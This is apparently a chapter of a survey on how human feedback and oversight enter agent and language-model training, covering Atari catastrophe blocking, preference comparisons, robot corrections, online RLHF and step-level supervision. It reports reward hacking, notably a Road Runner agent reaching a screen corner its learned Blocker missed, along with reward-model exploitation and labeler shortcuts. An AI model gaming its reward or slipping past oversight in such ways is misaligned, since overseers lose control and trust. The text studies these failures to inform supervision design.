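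One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between two objects, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that combined several parts. In a separate test, the trainer gave a TAMER robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball. A single reward later made it drive forward, because one reward was less than the robot predicted and so lowered its estimate of the reward for staying still. Under COACH, any reward for staying still would have strengthened the habit.

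The robot demonstration is weak evidence that COACH is better in general, because its only trainer had helped to design the method. The dog experiment is more relevant to the use of stored feedback, because it shows that a rating that was right for a beginner can be wrong for the same action a week later. A developer who treats old ratings as permanent scores may teach an agent to settle for behaviour that people praised only because it was better than what the agent had done before.

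### Blocking actions before they happen

A rating comes after the action, which is too late if the action breaks something. An agent that learns by trial and error normally has to make a mistake at least once to learn that it is a mistake. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether a person could prevent every serious mistake during training by watching the agent and stepping in.

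The researchers used three Atari games and chose a "catastrophe" for each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. An agent could avoid all of these by changing its action at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game. Catastrophes that begin with an error hundreds of frames earlier would have been much harder to block.

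For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher blocked it, a safe action replaced it, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a second neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set it to block any action it rated as even modestly likely to be catastrophic, because a needless block does little harm and the system is meant to prevent every catastrophe. The Blocker then took over from the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

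In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents with oversight caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is a 50-fold reduction but still one death every 10,000 frames.

Saunders and colleagues also tried giving the agent a large penalty for each catastrophe without blocking it, but the agent never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it no longer had recent experience of being penalized there. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%. A lesson learned early in training may therefore need protection for as long as training continues, which is an argument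 for some form of oversight at every stage.

The first version of the Road Runner Blocker failed in a more worrying way, because the agent eventually found a way around it. Agents in this game can gain points by dying at the right moment, because they then repeat the first level, where points are easier to get. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and for a long time deaths were rare. But after 16 million frames the agent learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait there for its pursuer. The Blocker did not block this because the corner looked unlike the examples it had learned from, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

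This is reward hacking against a learned copy of a human supervisor. The agent had no knowledge of the Blocker. It tried actions at random, and training reinforced those that the Blocker failed to stop and that earned reward. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames among the 20,000 used, retrained the Blocker, and cut the death rate by a factor of 20. That is encouraging, but they knew where to look for errors because deaths in a video game are easy to count.

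### What watching everything would cost

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time their method needs. The Blocker has to see a certain number of catastrophes, and the person has to sit through everything that happens between them:

C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total human time, t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to learn from. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Their product, C, is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

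Supervision took little human time only because the agent kept making mistakes. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, the same calculation would have been 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching, which is more than 300 eight-hour shifts. Even at a tenth of a second per observation, about the limit of human speed, it would take two weeks without a break.

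The coverage limit therefore gets worse as agents become more capable. They make fewer serious mistakes, so a person has to watch for longer to see enough mistakes, and is probably less alert when one occurs. Rare situations also make supervision take longer. Saunders and colleagues estimated that someone would have to oversee an agent for at least a year before it had reached all the ledges it could fall off in Montezuma's Revenge.

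"Trial without Error" suggests several ways to reduce the human labor required. The agent could deliberately look for catastrophes, ideally in a simulator, which would lower ρ. Or the person could take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations and return when it reaches a new one. Breaks are safe only if the system reliably recognizes new situations, which the Blocker failed to do in Road Runner.

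### Comparing short clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that an agent can learn from human feedback on a fairly small sample of its behaviour, so people don't have to watch everything it does. RLHF for language models grew out of this experiment.

Three processes ran at the same time. The agent practised, a person compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, and a reward model learned to predict the person's choices. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and the person could choose the better one, call it a tie or decline to compare them. The reward model summed its scores over each clip and used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict the choice. The agent trained to get a high score from the reward model. As the agent changed, the person compared clips of its new behaviour, and the reward model was updated with those choices.

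The researchers trained several reward models at once and, to avoid wasting questions, mostly asked about pairs on which the models disagreed. On some tasks, however, picking pairs at random worked better. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes answer carelessly even when the choice is obvious.

People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks without seeing the true reward. People made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, with mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the score with a comparable algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, agents trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly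 because the short clips people compared were confusing. Each result with real human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

Human time was cheap. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Further savings in human effort could therefore have cut the total by at most about $36.

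The researchers then taught agents tasks that nobody had written a reward for. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Nobody could have demonstrated a backflip by controlling the robot's joints, and it is hard to write a formula for a good one, but anyone can recognise one. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the results from videos, which is reasonable for a backflip.

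The timing of the comparisons mattered a great deal. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, agents often did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same few moves. Trained on clips of an unskilled agent, the reward model had learned only part of what makes good play, and the agent optimized for that part.

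These tests of timing used simulated answers computed from the game's true score, so careless or inconsistent people didn't cause the failure. Even when the judge is perfectly accurate, the agent can still turn out badly if feedback stops too early. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should give feedback throughout training. It is unclear whether language models need this as much, because they start from a policy that already behaves fairly sensibly.

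### Correcting a real robot

With robots, exploration can again be dangerous, and practice is slow because nobody can speed up a physical arm the way they can a game. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley reported the most impressive results so far from a person correcting a robot as it learns. They described their system, HIL-SERL, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

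A person first steers the robot through the task for about five minutes to collect some 200 camera images in which the task is complete and 1,000 in which it is not. A small network learns to tell them apart, usually with more than 95% accuracy. Its output serves as the reward, which is 1 when it classifies the task as complete and 0 otherwise. The person then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.

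After that the robot practises by itself while the person watches, holding a hand controller. If the arm gets stuck or heads for a position it can't recover from, the person briefly takes over. The system stores these corrections twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the data from the robot's own practice. Each training step draws equally from the two stores, so the robot trains on the human examples far more often than it would if all the data were sampled evenly.

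A purely imitative system would copy the corrections. HIL-SERL instead uses them as experience from which to estimate Q, the value of each action in each situation. It pushes its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards worth less. If γ were 0.98, success after 50 steps would be worth 0.36 and success after 100 steps only 0.13. The robot therefore has a reason to find a faster way of doing the task than the one the person showed it.

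The person corrects the robot a lot at first and less as it improves. Luo and colleagues advise against long corrections that carry the robot all the way to success, especially early on. Such corrections make the robot overestimate how good its situation was before the person stepped in, because the success came from the person.

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over. HG-DAgger had as many practice runs and roughly as many corrections, but it only imitated the corrections. Two tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, were too fast for a person to correct, so for those they compared HIL-SERL with a method that simply copied demonstrations.

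| Task | Hours of training | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting part of a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% |

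Across all tasks, imitation succeeded about half the time. The HIL-SERL robots were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation. Each figure in the table comes from 100 attempts, and even 100 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. That rate would be too high for many factories, but 100 straight successes is a remarkable result for a few hours of practice.

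The researchers also tested the robot on three tasks with some or all of the human help removed. Without demonstrations or corrections, it never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time with the memory card, never with the dashboard and always with the pan. The robot therefore needed live corrections to succeed reliably on the first two tasks, where it had to keep adjusting to what it saw and touched, but not on the third, which took a single quick movement.

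The theory of imitation learning concerns how close a learner can get to its expert. In HIL-SERL, the robot could surpass the person supervising it because that person supplied both corrections and labelled images. The corrections took the robot to places where success was possible, and the labelled images defined success. The labels had to be right, but the corrections could be clumsy because the robot could improve on them.

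### When the operator makes mistakes

Clumsy corrections slow a robot down. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, noticed that people are more consistent in some parts of a task than in others. People steering a robot made nearly the same movements each time they picked up a decorative knot, but their movements varied widely when they tried to hang it on a small hook, which suggests that they weren't sure what to do.

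Their system, SiLRI, copies people where they are consistent and relies on its own experience where they are not. It estimates both the operator's average action in each situation, β(s), and how much the operator's actions vary there. The robot's policy π(s) then learns by minimising

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) × ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ] / (λ(s) + 1)

The first term favours actions that lead to success, and the second penalises distance from what the operator would do. The weight λ(s) varies with the situation. When it is 0, the robot ignores the operator, and when it is 9, copying the operator accounts for 90% of the total weight. This weight rises when the robot's actions differ from the operator's by more than the operator's own variation would explain, and falls otherwise.

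On eight tasks with two kinds of robot arm, SiLRI took at most half as long as HIL-SERL to reach 90% success. After an hour of training, it hung the knot every time. HG-DAgger, which only imitates, fell to 40% success on this task as training continued, because more practice added more bad corrections. Zhao and colleagues also had a skilled and an unskilled operator teach the robot to push a T-shaped block. SiLRI averaged about 74% success across the two, with little variation, while HG-DAgger averaged 63% and varied much more. Two operators are too few to measure how much skill matters, so this result is only suggestive.

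HIL-SERL did much worse in these tests than in its creators' own. It hung the knot in none of 15 attempts and pushed the block correctly in only 27%. Zhao and colleagues let objects move up to 30 centimetres in each direction, compared with less than 10 in earlier experiments, and did not restrict how the arm could rotate. Researchers may also set up a rival's system less well than their own. Either way, the perfect scores in the Berkeley experiments depended partly on a small workspace, and they do not show that a few hours of correction will teach a robot any task a person can do.

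Supervision also took some skill unrelated to the task. Operators who stepped in at every small error made the robot too dependent on help, so Zhao and colleagues wrote a procedure for when to intervene. They also found that a network that recognised success in stored images with 95% accuracy still made many errors once the robot was practising, and they had operators correct these errors with a foot pedal. A robot can learn to produce whatever the network wrongly classifies as success, much as the Road Runner agent found the corner that its Blocker didn't recognise, but in this experiment an operator was present to notice.

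Researchers have also begun to use corrections with vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models start with broad skills, so a person should have less to teach. *Semantics-to-Contact* describes two approaches in its review of earlier work.

ConRFT combines copying with learning from success, and HAPO uses human interventions to steer the model away from unwanted movements. Both still have the robot learn a task as a whole. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises this because making delicate contact is a different problem from moving into position.

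Zhao and colleagues tested ConRFT, which closed a bin every time and picked up a spoon in 87% of attempts, as often as SiLRI did. But it never hung the knot, so a large model's general skills did not make up for a hard final step. When the researchers moved the spoon at the last moment, ConRFT's success rate fell to 60%, while SiLRI's fell only to 80%.

### Replacing the operator

A person who has to watch a robot for hours gets tired, reacts late and costs money, so several groups have tried to automate the corrections. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) begins by listing the situations in which people step in during HIL-SERL training: the arm hovers around one spot, moves away from its target, runs into an obstacle or gets stuck against the object it is handling.

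Their system, AutoSERL, handles these situations with a single recorded demonstration. If the arm strays more than two centimetres from the relevant stretch of the recording, the system guides it back, but never to a point it has already passed. If the arm stops making progress near the object, the system moves it to a safe position and replays the part of the recording that makes contact. Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions, the system switches them off permanently so the robot can find a better way to do the task than the one demonstrated.

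On five tasks that involved inserting plugs or hanging objects, robots trained with AutoSERL for 8 to 35 minutes succeeded in all 50 test attempts at each task. An earlier system with 20 demonstrations but no corrections succeeded in at most 20 of 50. AutoSERL also reached a perfect score at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. In these comparisons, however, everything started in the same position each time, which is when a single recording is most useful. People still labelled each attempt as a success or failure by hand.

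Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) went further in *UniIntervene++* and trained a second agent to decide what should control the robot. It can leave control with the robot's own policy, guide the arm back towards a demonstration, or run a program built from ready-made actions such as moving and gripping. Helping carries a small penalty, so the second agent learns to help only when the benefit is greater. It also sometimes withholds help to test what the robot can now do alone. Without these tests, a reliable helper could do all the work and hide whether the robot had improved.

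The table gives the averages across five tasks, including inserting a tube, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. UniIntervene is an earlier version that learned beforehand when to help and did not adapt during training.

| System | Success | Human intervention during training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

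UniIntervene++ succeeded more often than HIL-SERL, and people almost never had to intervene. UniIntervene matched HIL-SERL's success with about a third as much human intervention. AutoSERL needed slightly less intervention than UniIntervene but succeeded less often than HIL-SERL. AutoSERL also did worse in this comparison than in its creators' tests, and HIL-SERL had likewise done worse when Zhao and colleagues tested it, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Lin and colleagues also kept a person ready to take over for safety, which takes up that person's time even if they intervene in less than 1% of cases.

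People now do most of their work before training begins, when they choose the task, record demonstrations, write the ready-made movements and decide what counts as success. Machines have taken over getting an arm unstuck, which requires constant attention but little judgement. Other researchers still rely on people for this. *ReF-HIL* (September 2026) describes a system that starts from 20 demonstrations, has a person correct the robot throughout, and aims to get more out of each correction.

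### Why these tasks suit human supervisors

All of these experiments took place under conditions that make supervision easy. Most importantly, people could see whether the agent had succeeded. They could tell within seconds whether a timing belt was on its pulleys. When success was harder to see, supervision got worse, even in simple games. The agent that learned Qbert from confusing two-second clips never passed the first level.

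The supervisors could also usually do the task themselves. The corrections in HIL-SERL would have helped little if the operator who took over from the robot hadn't known how to get the plug into the socket. The backflip is an exception, since no one could have performed it with the robot's body, but people could quickly recognize a good one. None of the experiments tested a task that the supervisor could neither do nor judge, so they provide good evidence about the coverage limit but very little about the competence limit.

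Most of the robot tasks were also slow enough for someone with a hand controller to keep up. The exceptions needed changes: Saunders and colleagues had to slow their games down so that a person could react, and Luo and colleagues gave up on live corrections for the Jenga whip. An AI agent that edits hundreds of files in a few minutes is too fast for a person to follow unless its developer makes it pause, and pausing for a person at every step would make training extremely slow.

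Finally, each agent learned one narrow skill, whereas a general-purpose model constantly gets new kinds of request, so no one can list every skill it needs and supervise its practice on each. If there were a list of a thousand skills, one to two and a half hours of supervised practice on each would take 1,000 to 2,500 hours in total, which a company could easily afford. But even a small gap in the supervision can matter. One corner of the screen missing from the supervisor's examples was enough for the Road Runner agent to go wrong.

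## Experiments on when and where human feedback enters language-model training

In standard RLHF, people finish most of their comparisons before the policy starts to learn. Researchers have tried to improve on this by asking people for feedback more often, having them judge smaller pieces of work, and using preferences before fine-tuning begins. Atari agents did badly when human comparisons stopped early, but a language model already writes sensible text when RLHF begins, so it may need less feedback during training.

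### Asking people while the policy changes

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared offline and online collection of human feedback, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labelers picked the best of four outputs. In the offline version, every output came from the original model. In the online version, labelers kept receiving new outputs from the model being trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times along the way.

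Training paused whenever the labelers fell behind a schedule. After a fraction f of the training, the number of labels due was

N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − f)²)

where N₀ is the number collected before training began and N is the final total. Halfway through, the labelers should have supplied 75% of the labels still outstanding at the start. The schedule therefore spent most of their effort early, while still leaving some for the final policy.

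For two of the tasks, the model had to continue a book passage in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Online and offline feedback worked about equally well on these tasks, with 5,000 labels for each policy. Labelers split 50–50 on the cheerful passages and preferred the online policy's descriptive ones 52% of the time. Online feedback did better on summaries, where each policy had 60,000 labels. Labelers preferred the online policy's summaries of news articles 65% of the time. For summaries of Reddit posts, the figure is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its results table.

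These wins are uncertain because results vary between training runs. On the Reddit posts, the online policy trained with 60,000 labels lost to one trained with 30,000 labels in 60% of comparisons. More feedback should not make a policy worse, so luck in a single run probably affected the results nearly as much as the timing of the feedback did.

It is also unclear whether the winning summaries were good. The online policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source. For Reddit posts, labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they liked summaries that just copied the first three sentences slightly more. Ziegler and colleagues told the labelers to penalize inaccuracy but said nothing about copying, and they suspected that some labelers used copied text as a quick check for accuracy. This check worked fairly well, since 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of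 30 news summaries contained only claims that the source supported. But the same workforce supplied the training feedback and judged the results, so a policy that learned the labelers' shortcut more thoroughly would have looked better.

Online collection made careless labeling harder to catch in time, because a careless person's answers might have trained the reward model before the researchers identified the labeler.

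### Collecting feedback in rounds

Running the labelling system, reward-model training and policy training at the same time also caused engineering trouble. A bug in any one of them stopped all three, and the researchers often had to switch back to offline training to find it. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that people should label in batches instead. The developer collects a batch of comparisons, trains a reward model, holds it fixed while the policy learns, and then collects the next batch from the new policy. Labellers can take days over a batch, which leaves time to check their work.

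*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a weekly version of this that Anthropic adopted for an early assistant. Its reward models had become unreliable at high scores, probably because they had been trained on few comparisons between very good answers. The best current policy could produce such answers, so crowdworkers compared them, and the researchers used the old and new comparisons together to train a new reward model and a new policy. Because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, they collected comparisons of answers from several versions of the policy at once.

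To test whether the refreshed comparisons helped, the researchers trained two policies with 52 billion parameters, using the same settings and about 44,000 human comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all came from the original collection, mostly of answers from models without RLHF. The second policy's came in equal thirds from that collection, from comparisons involving answers a reward model had picked as the best of several, and from comparisons involving answers from earlier RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is better evidence for continued human feedback than the summarisation result, because people supplied every label and both policies had the same number. However, the experiment compared only one pair of runs and measured only helpfulness.

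Anthropic's final reward model was less accurate on data from later rounds. It predicted people's choices 74% of the time on the original comparisons, 70% on the picked-out answers and 67% on answers from the RLHF policies. Meta reported a related pattern in *Llama 2* (2023). Its reward model for helpfulness agreed with raters 81% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they saw almost no difference. As a model improves, more of its answers are nearly equal in quality, so a developer may need more comparisons to get the same improvement.

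For *Llama 2*, Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. The third version was trained only on answers from the second, and it became worse at rhyming. As with the Pong agent, training only on recent behaviour made the model forget something it had learned earlier. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Meta also changed its training algorithm between versions, so we can't tell how much the fresh feedback contributed.

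### Fresh answers without fresh labels

"Online" training can refer to two practices that require very different amounts of human work. In one, the policy learns from its own latest answers while a fixed reward model scores them, as in InstructGPT. In the other, people also keep judging those answers. Many results credited to "online feedback" come from experiments with no new human judgements.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, made it possible to study this. In its original form, DPO trains a policy on a stored set of comparisons, without a separate reward model and without having the policy write anything new. If people preferred answer A to answer B, the training error is

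−log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting one. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The difference inside σ is 0.1 × log(4), or 0.14, so the policy predicts that people prefer A only 53% of the time. The remaining error pushes the two probabilities further apart.

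Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared offline and online versions of a close relative of DPO. Both versions used the same stored comparisons, which a large preference model had labelled in place of human raters. The offline policies learned from these comparisons directly. For the online policies, the researchers trained a smaller preference model on the comparisons, then used it to judge the policy's own answers throughout training. The online policies reached a higher peak on all four datasets, though they received no extra labels from the large model.

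The researchers then tried to explain the gap. They saved every answer and label from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. Training on the data in its original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. The shuffled data brought little improvement on three datasets, though it closed much of the gap on the fourth. Using answers from a fully trained policy did not fix offline training either. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so answers could be slightly out of date. The most important factor seems to be that a policy gets feedback on its current mistakes, which is also the idea behind DAgger.

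In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using DPO. They varied how out of date the training answers could become by changing how often the latest version of the model wrote new ones. A reward model scored answers to ordinary user requests, and a program checked answers to mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on 500 competition problems and the share of comparisons won on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers.

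| Training | When the latest model writes new answers | AlpacaEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline | Only before training | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online | Every 10 training steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online | Every training step | 83.1% | 58.7% |

In mathematics, generating new answers every 100 steps did just as well, at 58.9%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from refreshing the answers periodically, and developers lose little by working in rounds. With a second model, GPT-4o, as the judge, AlpacaEval scores were lower but the gap was similar, with 38% for offline training and 60% for online. Since models judged the answers in both training and testing, some of the gain may reflect a style that models rate highly.

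A weak model can also learn less from its own latest answers than from other models' answers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models either on their own latest answers or on a fixed collection from other models, with a small preference model choosing the better answer in each pair. In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval from its own answers and 3.1 from the fixed collection. Zephyr, which started with a much lower score, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the fixed collection. After Zephyr had learned from the fixed collection, training on its own answers added another 12.5 points, while a second round on the fixed collection added 3.0. Phi-2, the smallest model, got slightly worse when it learned from its own answers first.

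Sun and colleagues argue that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer and later needs high-quality ones to refine its behaviour. This fits with the fact that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt the model never makes. Once the model does make good attempts, theory strongly favours sampling fresh answers from it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that methods restricted to the starting model's answers can be exponentially less efficient than one that keeps sampling from the current model.

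In all these experiments a model or program did the judging, so a good scorer is enough to get the benefit of fresh answers. Developers need new human judgments when the scorer becomes inaccurate. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the smaller preference model became less accurate as the policy's answers diverged from those the preference model had learned from, and the online policies eventually got worse as they continued to train against it. New human comparisons can restore accuracy, which is why Anthropic and Meta collected them. How often developers need new comparisons therefore depends on how quickly the policy's answers move beyond what its reward model can judge accurately.

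### Making each human label count

Returning to human raters often would take less human work if each comparison improved the reward model more. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) worked on this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter model. In their online method, a rater judges 64 pairs of answers, the reward model and the policy both update, and the new policy writes the next 64 pairs. If the reward model estimates that an answer has a 70% chance of beating another, the policy receives a signal of 0.7 − 0.5, or +0.2. An answer with a 40% chance gets −0.1. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse after a while, and the researchers prevented this by adding a small positive number to every signal.

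They also chose which answers raters would compare. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predict which of any two answers a rater would choose. The rater then sees the pair on which the predictions differ most. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the predictions differed least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most on the pair "positive" and "Neutral".

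With this method, fewer than 20,000 comparisons produced as good a policy as 200,000 did in offline RLHF. This is progress over a similar way of choosing questions that Christiano and colleagues tried in 2017, which sometimes did worse than picking pairs at random. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons would match a billion offline ones, but they extended fitted curves far beyond the data to get that figure, and nobody has tested it.

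A saving of this size would make continuous human feedback practical. At 64 comparisons a round, 20,000 comparisons take about 312 rounds. If 64 people worked in parallel and spent five minutes on each comparison, they would finish in 26 hours, plus computing time between rounds.

But no people took part. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, made every choice and also scored the finished policies. Its choices varied at random, as human choices do, but they were not affected by fatigue or by new shortcuts picked up halfway through. The summarisation labelers did rely on a shortcut, and a method that learns ten times as much from each comparison would presumably learn the shortcut faster too. The result therefore bears on the coverage limit but not the competence limit, as the researchers partly acknowledge when they suggest that people will need AI help to compare more complex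 answers.

### Marking the steps of a solution

A comparison or grade tells the model how good a whole answer was, but not which part made it good or bad. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. Process supervision gives it on every step of the work. The difference is easiest to see in mathematics. One problem that OpenAI gave its labelers describes a fraction equal to 2/5, whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and asks for the numerator. The answer is 14. Here is a solution with two mistakes:

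| Step | Mark |
|---|---|
| Call the numerator x. | Correct |
| The denominator is 3x − 7. | Correct |
| So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | Correct |
| So 5x = 2(3x − 7). | Correct |
| So 5x = 6x + 14. | Wrong: it should be 6x − 14 |
| So x = 14. | Wrong: the line above gives x = −14 |

The two mistakes cancel out, and the final answer of 14 is correct. Outcome supervision checks only that answer, so it rewards the whole solution and makes both mistakes more likely next time. Process supervision marks the fifth step as bad.

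Marking each step also provides more information than marking only the final answer when that answer is wrong. If the first mistake in a six-step solution is equally likely to be in any step, locating it adds log₂(6), or about 2.6 bits, to knowing that the solution failed. However, marking steps takes human work. A program can check the final answer, but until recently only a person could reliably find where a solution written in ordinary language went wrong.

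Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind on primary-school math problems. Process-based feedback reduced wrong answers only slightly. Models trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and models trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. When a reward model picked the best of 96 attempts, the error rates fell to 16.6% and 14.8%.

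Human feedback on individual steps appeared to improve the reasoning more. Among solutions with correct final answers, raters found a mistake in 12.4% after the best training on final answers alone, compared with 3.8% after training with a reward model that had learned from human step labels. These numbers are rough. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if both raters had to agree that a step was wrong, and rise to 22.8% if one objection was enough.

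Much of this improvement did not require step labels. When the policy learned from a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct, flawed reasoning fell to 5.5%, with no human-written steps apart from five worked examples. The reward model estimated after each step whether the solution would reach the correct answer, and its estimates matched the human step labels better than they matched the final-answer labels it had learned from. Perhaps detecting wrong steps was the easiest way to predict wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their set of problems.

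Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, made the same comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labeling. OpenAI's labelers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. To avoid spending labelers' time on obvious errors, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The reward model had missed at least one mistake in each of these solutions, and a labeler could mark where it occurred.

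The reward model scored many attempts at each problem and selected the one it rated most likely to be correct at every step. The selected solutions were correct for 78% of a set of competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, its selections were correct for 73% of questions, compared with 64% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61% for taking the most common answer. The researchers did not train a policy with these rewards, so the results are evidence about choosing between finished solutions. They don't show what happens when a model is trained to earn high scores from the reward model.

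The two reward models had also learned from different solutions. To control for this, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, and those trained on step marks did better than those trained on outcome marks at every amount of data. The large reward model supplied these marks because human labelling would have cost too much. The experiment therefore shows that finer feedback helps, and that a model trained on human labels can take over the labelling.

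### Whether people still need to mark the steps

Since then, researchers have mostly looked for ways to get marks for each step without people. One method estimates a step's value by having a model finish the solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. If eight in ten attempts succeed from before the step and only one in ten from after it, the step probably contains a mistake. This works only when a program can recognise the right final answer.

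Formal tools can check some steps directly. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes rewriting each step of a solution as a separate logical claim and using Z3, a program that tests whether logical statements are consistent, to check whether the step follows. These marks train a reward model that can be used on ordinary text. Where such a tool applies, a person's mark adds little, since fatigue and human misconceptions don't affect the tool.

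Other tasks have no such tool, so another model gives the marks. In *PRO-Step* (September 2026), a model labelled each step taken by systems that search documents to answer questions. The research team agreed with 84% of the labels on 50 complete attempts. A second check measured agreement with a frontier model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The labels were least dependable where a step had no visible result to check, which is where a careful human marker would be most useful. It is unclear whether human markers would agree with one another on those steps, as *PRO-Step* attributes the disagreement to the subjective question of whether a thought adds useful information.

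Finer feedback also helps with writing tasks that have no steps. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes turning each of 130,000 user requests into a list of yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a text contains three commas. A large model scored every answer on each requirement, and programs helped score those that could be checked automatically. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these scores improved on all five tests. Training on single scores from reward models gave mixed results, though one reward model did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval.

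No person labelled any of this training data, but people still had to correct the training signal. In early runs, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, apparently because an overview satisfied many of the requirements. The researchers then added a requirement to every list that the answer address the request directly. This took one human judgement about a pattern across many answers, which is far less work for people than marking every answer.

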